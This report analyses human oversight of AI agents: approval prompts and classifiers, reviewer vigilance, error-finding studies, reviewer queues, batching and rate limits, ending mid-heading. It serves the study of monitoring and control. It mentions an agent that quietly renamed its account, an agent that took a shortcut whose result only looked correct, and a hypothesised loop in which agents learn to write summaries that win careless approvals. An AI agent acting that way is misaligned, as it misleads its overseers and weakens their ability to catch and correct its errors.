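| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Asking a person as well as the classifier would have stopped only six more commands.

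Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare people who saw it early with other people who saw it late. People who click through prompts without reading them get through more prompts, so they may be more common in the late group. That could explain part of the drop unless the vendor chose at random when to show the command, and Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose.

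With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6 percent by only about two points. The experiment's setting raises bigger doubts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result while announcing that it would make the automated mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad approval had no consequences for them. Their expertise is also unclear, because the article calls them professional testers, but a chart caption reproduced in a blog post of the same title by the software developer Simon Willison, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), calls them developers. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for this experiment, although a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

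Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11 percent.

Data from people using agents for their own work partly answers the objection about the setting. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in the automated mode. However, users chose the mode themselves, perhaps to suit the task, and an AI model graded the harm. The evidence is good enough to conclude that routine approval prompts stop few dangerous commands, but other organisations can't assume that their own reviewers would catch 13.6 percent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

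### Why people miss rare errors

In 1948, Mackworth reported that people watching for occasional brief signals detected fewer of them after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so adding "please review carefully" to an approval prompt may not help.

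Researchers still disagree about the cause. Watchers may become worse at telling signals from everything else, or more reluctant to report a signal they are unsure of. Some early work suggested that reluctance matters more when events come slowly, and that the reduced ability to distinguish signals matters more when they come fast. Klein and Feltmate add that watchers may stop looking for a while, which can resemble a mixture of the two.

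Unlike Mackworth's signals, a permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for X-ray screening, where the image remains until the expert moves on. Rarity can explain misses there that time pressure can't. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of them did.

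Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that breast-screening specialists missed 30 percent of a set of cancers during their normal clinical work, where cancers are rare, and 12 percent of the same cancers in a session where cancers were common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a luggage-screening game found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

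One explanation is that people who seldom find anything learn to stop searching sooner. This saves a lot of time and makes sense when most searches find nothing, but it also means that reviewers learn to look less closely at an agent that rarely makes errors.

But rarity alone can't explain Anthropic's result. Wolfe's participants missed 30 percent of the rare targets, while Anthropic's testers missed 86 percent. One likely reason is that Wolfe's participants knew what they were looking for, whereas the testers were trying to code and had to notice the danger on their own.

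Many prompts are also hard to judge even when the user reads them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the user approved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust.

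### When more prompts catch fewer errors

Suppose the database agent asks for approval of all 360 changes it makes in an hour, and 1 percent of them are wrong. If its reviewer behaved like Anthropic's testers, they would catch 17 percent of the errors in the first 50 prompts and 5 percent afterwards. The alternative is to ask about only 50 changes and let the rest through:

| Changes the reviewer sees | Errors among them | Errors caught in the first hour |
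|---|---|---|
| All 360 | 3.6 | 0.24 |
| The 50 riskiest, containing half the errors | 1.8 | 0.31 |
| 50 at random | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The reviewer can catch more errors with a seventh of the prompts, but only if someone can tell which changes are risky. The 50 prompts must contain at least 39 percent of the errors to beat asking about every change. Selecting the riskiest changes also makes errors more common among the prompts, which should raise the catch rate further. Choosing changes at random would leave most of the errors unreviewed and make the reviewer only a little more attentive.

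The calculation assumes that attention drops abruptly after 50 prompts, and no experiment has measured the curve in between. Whatever the curve's shape, adding harmless prompts gives the reviewer no new errors to catch, so any drop in attention they cause can only reduce the number of errors caught.

After-the-fact reviews work differently, because an error that survives one review can still be caught in the next. Suppose a half-hourly review removes 17 percent of the existing errors. Two quarter-hourly reviews that each remove 5 percent would together remove only 9.75 percent. To break even, each would have to remove 8.9 percent. Reviewing twice as often therefore helps only if the catch rate falls by less than about half. This assumes that the second review catches the same share of the errors the first one missed, but a reviewer who doesn't recognise a bad merge at 10:00 probably won't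 recognise it at 10:15.

### Finding errors in an agent's record

Reviewers who read a record of the agent's work get more information than a single prompt provides, but they also have far more to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find errors in such records. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

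In the first study, participants supervised the agent as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39 percent of wrong answers from a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent from a text with clickable evidence, and 65 percent from a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary covered different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. The flowchart format may also have contributed, because it shows little except the agent's process, and participants often explained their mistakes by saying that the process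 had looked reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface, with links from each requirement to the relevant screenshot. Each participant judged eight answers, half with the new interface and half with a version of the old one:

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
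| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. Judging by the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. The new design saved time but made people more confident in their mistakes. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in catching errors, but its results show no sign of one.

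The participants also had favourable conditions. They knew that judging the answer was their whole job, they had about five minutes for each, and many used the browser to do the task themselves. Reviewers can't check long records that way. Wang and colleagues found evidence against the error in most of the failed runs they studied, but they left out seven records of more than 200,000 characters because nobody could read them in one pass.

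### Checking code that looks finished

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do between receiving an agent's work and accepting it. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a set of tests in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning that it passed the tests but broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

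Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39 percent. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again revealed nothing. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero. The researchers recorded how far participants got:

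| Step | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. They checked something in over 90 percent of the tasks, but most failures came from checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. Prompting these people to check more often would probably have produced more checks of the same kind.

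Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect (79 percent). The time they spent was more informative, as they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants fixed 27.8 percent of silent defects before this feedback and 51.4 percent after it. They checked no more often in the second half, but they recognised defects more reliably. Practice may have contributed to the improvement, since every participant received the feedback before the second half.

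Participants also seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers call this finding suggestive. Defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with fix rates ranging from 8 to 75 percent, so the overall rate of 39 percent depends on which defects the researchers planted.

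### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these failures result from how developers design agents. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the system needs help. Agents add to the problem because the same user who wants the task finished also has to judge, at each prompt, whether to let the agent continue. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that overseeing an agent erodes attention in the short run and expertise in the long run.

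They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, a tired reviewer's careless approval reinforces whatever behavior led to it. Agents could then learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that make further careless approvals more likely.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Anthropic's figures and decades of vigilance research support the claim that reviewers lose attention within a session. The claim that they lose skill over the long term rests more on self-reports and on studies of other activities, such as essay writing with a chatbot. Dissanayake and colleagues found no relation between people's experience with agents and the number of silent defects they fixed, but this is weak evidence against lasting damage because 36 people are too few to reveal a modest effect. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent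 of the defects and beginners 17 percent, so a real loss of skill would leave many more defects unfixed. The feedback loop remains a hypothesis, since nobody has yet shown it in a deployed agent.

Some critics expect people to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

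Fieldwork by the research institute Data & Society shows how much expertise a useful review can require. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell, so the two works are not independent. The report divides oversight into auditing finished work, monitoring work in progress, and steering, which means setting instructions and limits beforehand.

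The auditing case concerned fruit flies filmed while a light went on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed and then average across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range, and the team discovered the shortcut only by going through the agent's steps. A reviewer who looked only at results would have approved a method that could fail on the next batch of flies.

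A researcher monitored the analysis with a simple graph of the flies' left and right legs. The two lines should alternate when a fly walks, so a glance shows whether the analysis has gone badly wrong. But the graph can look fine when every label is off by one video frame, an error that occurs when an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one. The laboratory didn't watch its agents continuously, so this example shows what a good live display might contain but doesn't show how well live watching works.

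When the scientists steered the agent with short instructions, it had to guess at the method and did slightly worse in one small test. Detailed instructions prevented some of those guesses, but the scientists then had to work out much of the method themselves. Passi and Singh conclude that reviewers need training and relevant expertise as well as time and authority, and that developers should let reviewers trace each part of a result back to the steps that produced it.

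### Fewer and weightier decisions

People may become careless because agents ask them too many trivial questions, in which case better questions could restore their attention. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval but only 3 percent of its permission prompts. They clearly engage more with plans, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they catch more errors. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred to check in at important milestones, which also shows what people want rather than whether they would catch more errors.

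Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) analysed results from 113 people without a software background who supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group reviewed every action one by one. Another first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that reviewed every action (95 percent interval 8.1 to 32.1).

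People with standing rules let 148 unrequested actions through, and they approved 133 of those themselves when the agent asked. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had mostly postponed decisions instead of making each one more consequential. The simulated day was also short. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, in which case removing seven of them couldn't restore much attention. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that fewer prompts are enough by themselves, but it provides little evidence about sessions with hundreds of prompts.

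Overreach was also common in this experiment, accounting for seven of the 18 actions, and the people who were asked to approve each action blocked roughly 60 percent of it. That is over four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. The tasks and people were too different for a direct comparison, but research on rare targets predicts a gap in this direction.

If reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, an organisation can plant some to make them more common. Airports already do this by projecting images of weapons into scans of real bags. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T among similar shapes, when only one display in ten contained one. Adding 50 displays with a known T and immediate feedback to a series of 250 helped the students find more of the real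 ones, without more false alarms. Many other remedies had failed in earlier experiments, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at.

Planting targets also has limits. Becker and colleagues found that it helped mainly with targets that resembled the planted ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version, which used bursts of frequent targets, also raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases improved detection no more than having two people read each scan. Rewards are another way to make a decision matter more. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards for different targets improved detection of rare ones, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

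An organisation can also use planted errors to measure its own catch rate. If the database agent's reviewer finds 20 of 50 planted bad merges, the catch rate for bad merges is about 40 percent, give or take 14 points. That figure doesn't cover other errors, such as swapped dates of birth, and the organisation has to remove the planted merges before anyone relies on them. It could compare the rate at the start and end of a shift to see whether that reviewer needs shorter sessions, and before and after a change in schedule to see whether more frequent reviews catch more errors or fewer.

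## What happens when approvals wait in a queue or are batched?

A person who oversees one agent can often answer its approval requests immediately. With ten agents, a request may well arrive while the person is still handling another request, and the time it waits in the queue adds to the correction delay L.

### One reviewer, many agents

The standard model of a queue with one server gives the average time from a request to its answer:

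average time = review time / (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the reviewer's time that incoming requests would fill. Suppose ten agents each ask for a review once an hour, and a review takes 5 minutes on average. The requests would fill 50 minutes of every hour, so utilisation is 83 percent. The average time from request to completed review is then 30 minutes, including 25 minutes of waiting for the reviewer to start.

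| Agents | Utilisation | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 min |
| 8 | 67% | 15 min |
| 10 | 83% | 30 min |
| 11 | 92% | 60 min |
| 12 | 100% | grows without limit |

The eleventh agent adds only a tenth more work but doubles the average time. With twelve agents, the reviewer would have exactly enough time if requests arrived evenly. But they arrive unevenly, and the reviewer can't use a quiet ten minutes at 9:00 to answer requests that arrive at 11:00. The reviewer has no spare time to catch up later, so the queue keeps growing.

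The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, at an average rate that stays the same however long the queue gets. It also assumes that review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few very long ones, and that a single reviewer takes the requests in order without breaks. The 30-minute figure is a long-run average that a queue this busy takes many hours to reach, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue would average somewhat less.

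Requests wait only because review times and the gaps between requests vary. If every review took exactly 5 minutes, the average time from request to decision with ten agents would fall from 30 minutes to 17.5. If requests also arrived exactly 6 minutes apart, none would wait. With the variation the formula assumes, about one request in seven takes more than an hour.

Reviewers can also answer faster by sharing a queue. Two reviewers who share one queue for twenty agents answer in about 16 minutes on average, compared with 30 if each handles ten agents separately, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. This works only if both understand all twenty agents' work well enough to judge it.

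### Agents that stop and agents that carry on

An endless queue can't form at an approval gate, because an agent that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests. Suppose each agent works for an hour on average, asks for approval and stops until the answer comes. The table compares this with agents that carry on working and keep asking once an hour:

| Agents | Time to an answer if they carry on | Time to an answer if they stop | Share of time working if they stop |
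|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 min | 8 min | 89% |
| 10 | 30 min | 12 min | 84% |
| 12 | no limit | 15 min | 80% |
| 20 | no limit | 41 min | 59% |

If each approval lets an agent work for an hour, a reviewer who completes 12 reviews an hour can keep at most 12 agents working on average. Twenty agents that stop for approval therefore do about as much work as 12 that never wait, and adding a twenty-first lengthens the queue but adds almost no output.

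Agents that keep working while they wait for approval lose no time, but they add more unreviewed changes. If ten agents each change 6 records a minute, as the database agent does, each makes an average of 180 further changes between a request and its answer. With eleven agents, each makes 360. Agents that stop make no further changes, but their earlier changes remain live. If a billing system acts on each record 10 minutes after it changes, a 12-minute wait is too long even if the agent has stopped.

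If errors multiply at growth rate g, the damage in the one-reviewer model increases between request and answer by an average factor of

1 / (1 − g × average time)

Suppose bad merges double every 10 minutes. With seven agents, requests take 12 minutes on average, and the damage grows 5.9-fold on average, compared with 2.3-fold if every request took exactly 12 minutes. With eight agents, requests take 15 minutes on average, and the formula no longer works because the rare long waits do so much damage that the average has no limit, at least until the agent runs out of records to spoil.

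A company that lets agents keep working while they wait for approval needs a reviewer with plenty of spare time, especially if errors can spread. If the company makes agents stop until their work is approved, it can keep the reviewer busier and let the agents wait.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

The roboticists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich worked on the same problem for people who control several robots. Their formula is:

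number of machines = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to set it going again. Dividing neglect time by interaction time, then adding one for the machine the person is currently dealing with, estimates how many machines one person can manage. If agents work for an hour and then need 5 minutes of attention, the estimate is 13 (60/5 + 1).

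This is an upper limit because it assumes each machine needs attention just as the person becomes free. If thirteen agents request approval at random times and stop until they get it, a request takes 17 minutes on average instead of 5, and the reviewer is still idle 15 percent of the time.

Neglect time is also harder to know for an AI agent than for a robot that stops or drives into a wall. An agent may work for an hour before it asks anything, even though its work went wrong after ten minutes. To contain the bad merges in the earlier example, even a perfect reviewer has to start a review at least every 16 minutes. If reviewing takes 6 of those minutes, the neglect time is 10 minutes and the formula gives 2.7, so one person could supervise two such agents, regardless of how often they ask for help.

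Short turns also lower the number of agents one person can keep busy. The median turn in Claude Code lasts 45 seconds. A programmer who needs a minute to read and reply after each turn of that length could keep 1.75 agents busy. If the programmer runs five, most of them will be waiting most of the time.

### Waiting at Anthropic

Many of Anthropic's own staff work this way. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and they call human attention the bottleneck. According to a Korean summary of the study's methods, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), agent hours cover sessions that employees started themselves. They include the hours of subagents, the helpers an agent launches, and exclude waits of more than 30 minutes. Employee hours are the number of staff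 times 40 hours a week. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80 percent of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for human input.

Approval requests probably account for little of this waiting. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, describes the agents as waiting for instructions, for someone to confirm a result, or for the next direction. An agent that has finished its task therefore counts as waiting if its window stays open while its user is at a meeting. Anthropic says Claude Code sessions inside the company run by default in the automated mode, where a classifier answers most permission prompts.

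Nights could make an even bigger difference. Suppose an agent works for 3 hours during the day, waits 1 hour in total for replies, and then stays open for 15 hours until its user comes back in the morning. It has spent 84 percent of the time waiting, or 25 percent if waits of more than 30 minutes are left out. The 80 percent is therefore strong evidence of a daytime bottleneck only if it leaves out long waits, as the count of agent hours does.

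Agents also lose time when no person is involved. The developer Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed coding agents overnight as they built 11 features of a phone app, one after another. Another agent approved the plans, and two AI reviewers checked the code. The model was working for only 26 percent of the 14.6 hours. The rest went to tests, builds, simulator checks, other tool calls and idle time. Anthropic's study counts tool use as work, so the two percentages measure different things, but the log gives reason to doubt that output would rise fivefold if people answered at once.

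The software engineer Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, since an idle agent makes no new errors. The queue formula also implies that either the reviewer has idle time or the agents wait.

Reading is a harder limit. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the hours for four groups of departments. The last column shows how much a person could read in ten hours a week:

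| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Share readable in 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 2% |

Nobody needs to read everything a coding agent writes, since much of it is of no interest once the code works. But checking is much slower than reading at 250 words a minute. Engineers could not review all of it even at five times that speed, so the important choice is which 2 percent they review.

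Agents give reviewers little help in choosing which request to answer next. One engineer at Anthropic compared them to children who make as much fuss over an unopened juice box as over a cut finger. Suppose a tenth of the requests from the ten agents in the first example are urgent, the agents mark them accurately, and the reviewer always takes those next. Urgent requests then get an answer in under 10 minutes on average instead of 30, and the others take only 2 minutes longer. If every agent marks every request as urgent, the average for all requests goes back to 30 minutes.

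### Batching

Before deciding on a request, a reviewer has to find the right log and remember what the agent was supposed to do. Suppose this preparation takes 3 minutes and the decision takes 2. Ten separate reviews then take 50 minutes. If the reviewer does all ten together and has to prepare only once, they take 23 minutes.

The cost is delay. If a request arrives every 6 minutes and the reviewer waits until there are ten, the first waits 54 minutes before the reviewer starts. The table assumes evenly spaced requests and a reviewer who sends each answer as soon as it is ready:

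| Batch size | Reviewer's time per hour | First request's wait for the batch to fill | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 min | 0 min | 5 min |
| 2 | 35 min | 6 min | 9 min |
| 5 | 26 min | 24 min | 21 min |
| 10 | 23 min | 54 min | 41 min |

Reviewing requests in pairs saves more than half as much reviewer time as reviewing them in batches of ten, with less than a quarter of the delay. When requests arrive at random, working in pairs can even get answers out faster than reviewing one at a time, because the time saved shortens the queue. At the same average arrival rate, a reviewer who always takes 5 minutes per request answers in 17.5 minutes on average, while one who works in pairs answers in about 11.

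The reviewer can take whatever requests are waiting each time they become free, rather than fixing the batch size in advance. In a quiet hour, that is usually one request. If twenty agents together send one request every 3 minutes, the batches settle at about three requests, and an answer takes about 10 minutes on average. A reviewer handling those requests one at a time couldn't keep up, since the work would take 100 minutes per hour. Waiting for batches of ten would let the reviewer keep up, but an answer would take 27.5 minutes on average.

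Batching approvals in tens can be dangerous if agents keep working while they wait. The database agent that asked first would make 354 more changes in the 59 minutes before it got an answer. Agents that stop working would sit idle until the batch is reviewed.

Because of that difference, Fortin (2026) advises people to answer blocking questions as they come and read finished work once or twice a day. The advice appears in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, a post on the blog of Kin, a product that handles approvals for agents. One developer Fortin mentions batches even the blocking questions into a single half-hour every morning. An agent that asks at a random time would then wait about 12 hours.

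Kin also groups requests in a riskier way. Once an app has made 10 requests within a minute, Kin collects any further ones into a single hold, which the user approves or rejects as a whole. The user gets fewer prompts but no longer decides each case. If 1 percent of changes are wrong, a hold of 100 record changes has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one error. Approving that hold lets the error through, while rejecting it also discards about 99 good changes. A single answer makes more sense when the requests repeat one action, such as the same correction to 100 addresses, and the user can check the rule behind them.

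### Approving plans

A plan also groups many actions under one answer, but the user gives that answer before any work starts. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of permission prompts. An instruction leads to about 10 actions on average, so if the agent asked before each one and the answers were independent, users would reject at least one action for 26 percent of instructions. Asking once about the plan would lead to a rejection more often, with a tenth of the interruptions.

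Rejecting a plan also wastes less work than rejecting the tenth command. But Anthropic found that in a typical Claude Code session, people make most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes most of those about how to do it. People who approve a plan are therefore reviewing the part of the work they already direct, and they don't see most of Claude's own choices. For example, the agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" could have shown its user a sensible plan to ask Alex Turner where the code is, copy it and start the server, without mentioning that it would rename its account.

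A company can have people approve both plans and a few kinds of individual action. Fortin lists sending anything outside the team, merging into the main version of the code, deleting data and spending money. These actions are rare enough in most work that they would add little to the queue, and approving a plan can't make them safe in advance.

### Code that waits until morning

Programmers have long used pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone has to approve before they join the main code. An agent that submits its work this way can start another task while the proposal waits, and any errors in the proposal don't take effect in the meantime. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents work overnight to improve scores on the company's tests and return finished pull requests for people to review by morning, according to Anthropic. Adobe's engineers also receive finished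 pull requests from agents, for web pages that cover more than 90 countries.

The reviewer then finds a whole night's work at once. If 11 pull requests are waiting at 9:00 and each takes half an hour, the average one gets its answer after 3 hours and the last at 14:30. Nothing breaks in the meantime if the changes are independent, but if each builds on the one before, an error in the second can spoil the nine that follow, even though none has reached the main code. Blahunka's features were added one at a time, so a person who reviewed them only the next day would have had this problem. In that run, the AI reviewers checked each feature before the next one started.

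Faster agents bring this queue closer to its limit. According to the Korean summary, the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) per engineer at Anthropic is 5.1 times its December 2025 level. Suppose a reviewer elsewhere used to spend 15 percent of the day on reviews of 30 minutes each, and the amount of code grew by the same factor. Reviews would then take up 77 percent of the day, and the average time to an answer would rise from 35 minutes to a little over 2 hours. If the reviewer had started at 20 percent, reviews would need more than 100 percent of the day and the backlog would never clear.

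Reviewers can shorten the queue by checking each change less carefully, but they then catch fewer errors. There is no sign so far that this has done serious harm at Anthropic, where staff deleted or reverted code written by agents about as often as code written by hand. But that comparison doesn't count errors that nobody has found. The other option, which Fortin also recommends, is to start no new work until the backlog has shrunk. The agents then wait for the reviewer, as they would at an approval gate, but only once the queue is full.

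### When every agent asks at once

A power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, showed what can happen when requests aren't independent. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo's self-driving taxis froze and caused traffic jams. The cars have a remote approval queue. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes human "fleet response" agents who answer the cars' questions about situations on the road.

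Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how a backlog of confirmation requests formed when nearly a third of the city lost power. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in "a concentrated spike". Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these confirmations out of caution when it first deployed the cars, and said it was now adapting them to its current scale.

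Waymo doesn't say how many requests there were, how many people answered them or how long the cars waited, but a made-up example shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose a team can answer 10 requests a minute and normally gets 4, but a power cut raises that to 15 for an hour. By the end of the hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one has to wait 30 minutes. Once requests fall back to 4 a minute, the team needs another 50 minutes to clear the backlog. Over the whole day, the team uses only about 45 percent of its capacity, so a manager who looked at the daily average would think it had plenty to spare.

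Requests from AI agents can also arrive in bursts. If twenty agents use one database and it goes down, all of them may ask for help within a minute. Claude Code could add to such a spike because it returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. One faulty update could trigger this in many sessions at once.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars stopped and asked for help when unsure, as their designers intended. That is a safe default for one car on a quiet street, but it did harm when many cars stopped at busy junctions. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) observed that some robotaxis blocked others. Clearing a jam could therefore depend on which car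 got help first. A remote team that takes requests in order and treats each car separately may answer one that can't move until another has gone.

An approval gate therefore limits harm only if the agent can wait safely. The database agent can wait safely if it stops between two changes. If it stops halfway through moving customer records from one system to another, some may be missing from both until the reviewer answers.

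Waymo's main remedy is to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. If the cars then send fewer requests, the queue will be shorter, but Waymo will rely more on the cars' decisions. On the day of the power cut, Waymo paused the service, instructed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

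## Does slowing agents down or making their actions reversible help?

An organisation that can't review its agents any faster can instead change how they act. If an agent works more slowly, it takes fewer actions between an error and its correction. If its actions are easy to reverse, wrong actions do less lasting harm.

### Setting a rate limit

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. One common way to enforce it is the token bucket:

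1. The bucket starts full, for example with 5 tokens.
2. A program adds a token at fixed intervals, such as every 72 seconds, unless the bucket is already full.
3. The agent spends one token on each action.
4. When the bucket is empty, the agent has to wait for the next token.

The refill rate sets the agent's average speed, and the size of the bucket sets how many actions it can take in a burst. To choose a refill rate, a company can start from the damage it is willing to accept:

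limit = tolerable number of wrong actions / longest time to correction

In the running example, an error can last up to 36 minutes. If the company can tolerate 30 wrong records, the limit is 30/36, or 0.83 changes a minute instead of 6. A full bucket of 5 tokens would let the agent make 35 changes in that time, so the company would have to lower the refill rate to 0.69 a minute to stay within 30.

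This assumes that every change after the error is wrong and that the first review finds the problem. If only one change in ten is wrong, 8.3 changes a minute would be acceptable and this agent would need no limit. If a reviewer might miss the error once, it can last 66 minutes and the limit falls to 0.45 changes a minute.

Slowing the agent also makes its changes easier to review. At 0.83 changes a minute, 25 build up between reviews, so a reviewer with 6 minutes has up to 14 seconds for each one instead of 2.

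The limit can help even more with errors that multiply. If bad merges spread only when the agent makes further merges, cutting its speed from 6 changes a minute to 0.83 lengthens the doubling time from 10 minutes to 72. In the containment model, with half-hourly reviews by a perfect reviewer, the damage then changes by a factor of 0.07 per cycle instead of 2.7. The reviewer with a 36 percent catch rate, who couldn't contain the error on any schedule before, gets the factor down to 0.88. The limit doesn't help in this way if other systems copy the bad records and spread them at their own speed.

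### What a rate limit can miss

Limiting each agent separately doesn't keep the total number of errors within a safe limit. Twenty agents that each make 0.83 changes a minute could together spoil 600 records in 36 minutes if they all follow the same faulty instruction. To keep the total within 30 records, they would have to draw tokens from one shared bucket, which would leave each agent with one change every 24 minutes.

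The limit also has to count effects instead of commands, because a single command can delete thousands of files. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's actions until it has checked the whole task. In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder it had permission to change, so an ordinary folder restriction would have allowed it. The system counted the files the command would delete, found they exceeded a cap, and cancelled the deletion.

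No rate limit protects against a single irreversible act, which uses only one token. Suppose 0.8 percent of the database agent's changes were irreversible, the share Anthropic found among its customers' tool calls. Slowing the agent to 0.83 changes a minute would increase the average time between irreversible changes from 21 minutes to 150, but each one would do as much harm as before.

### Five seconds in 2010

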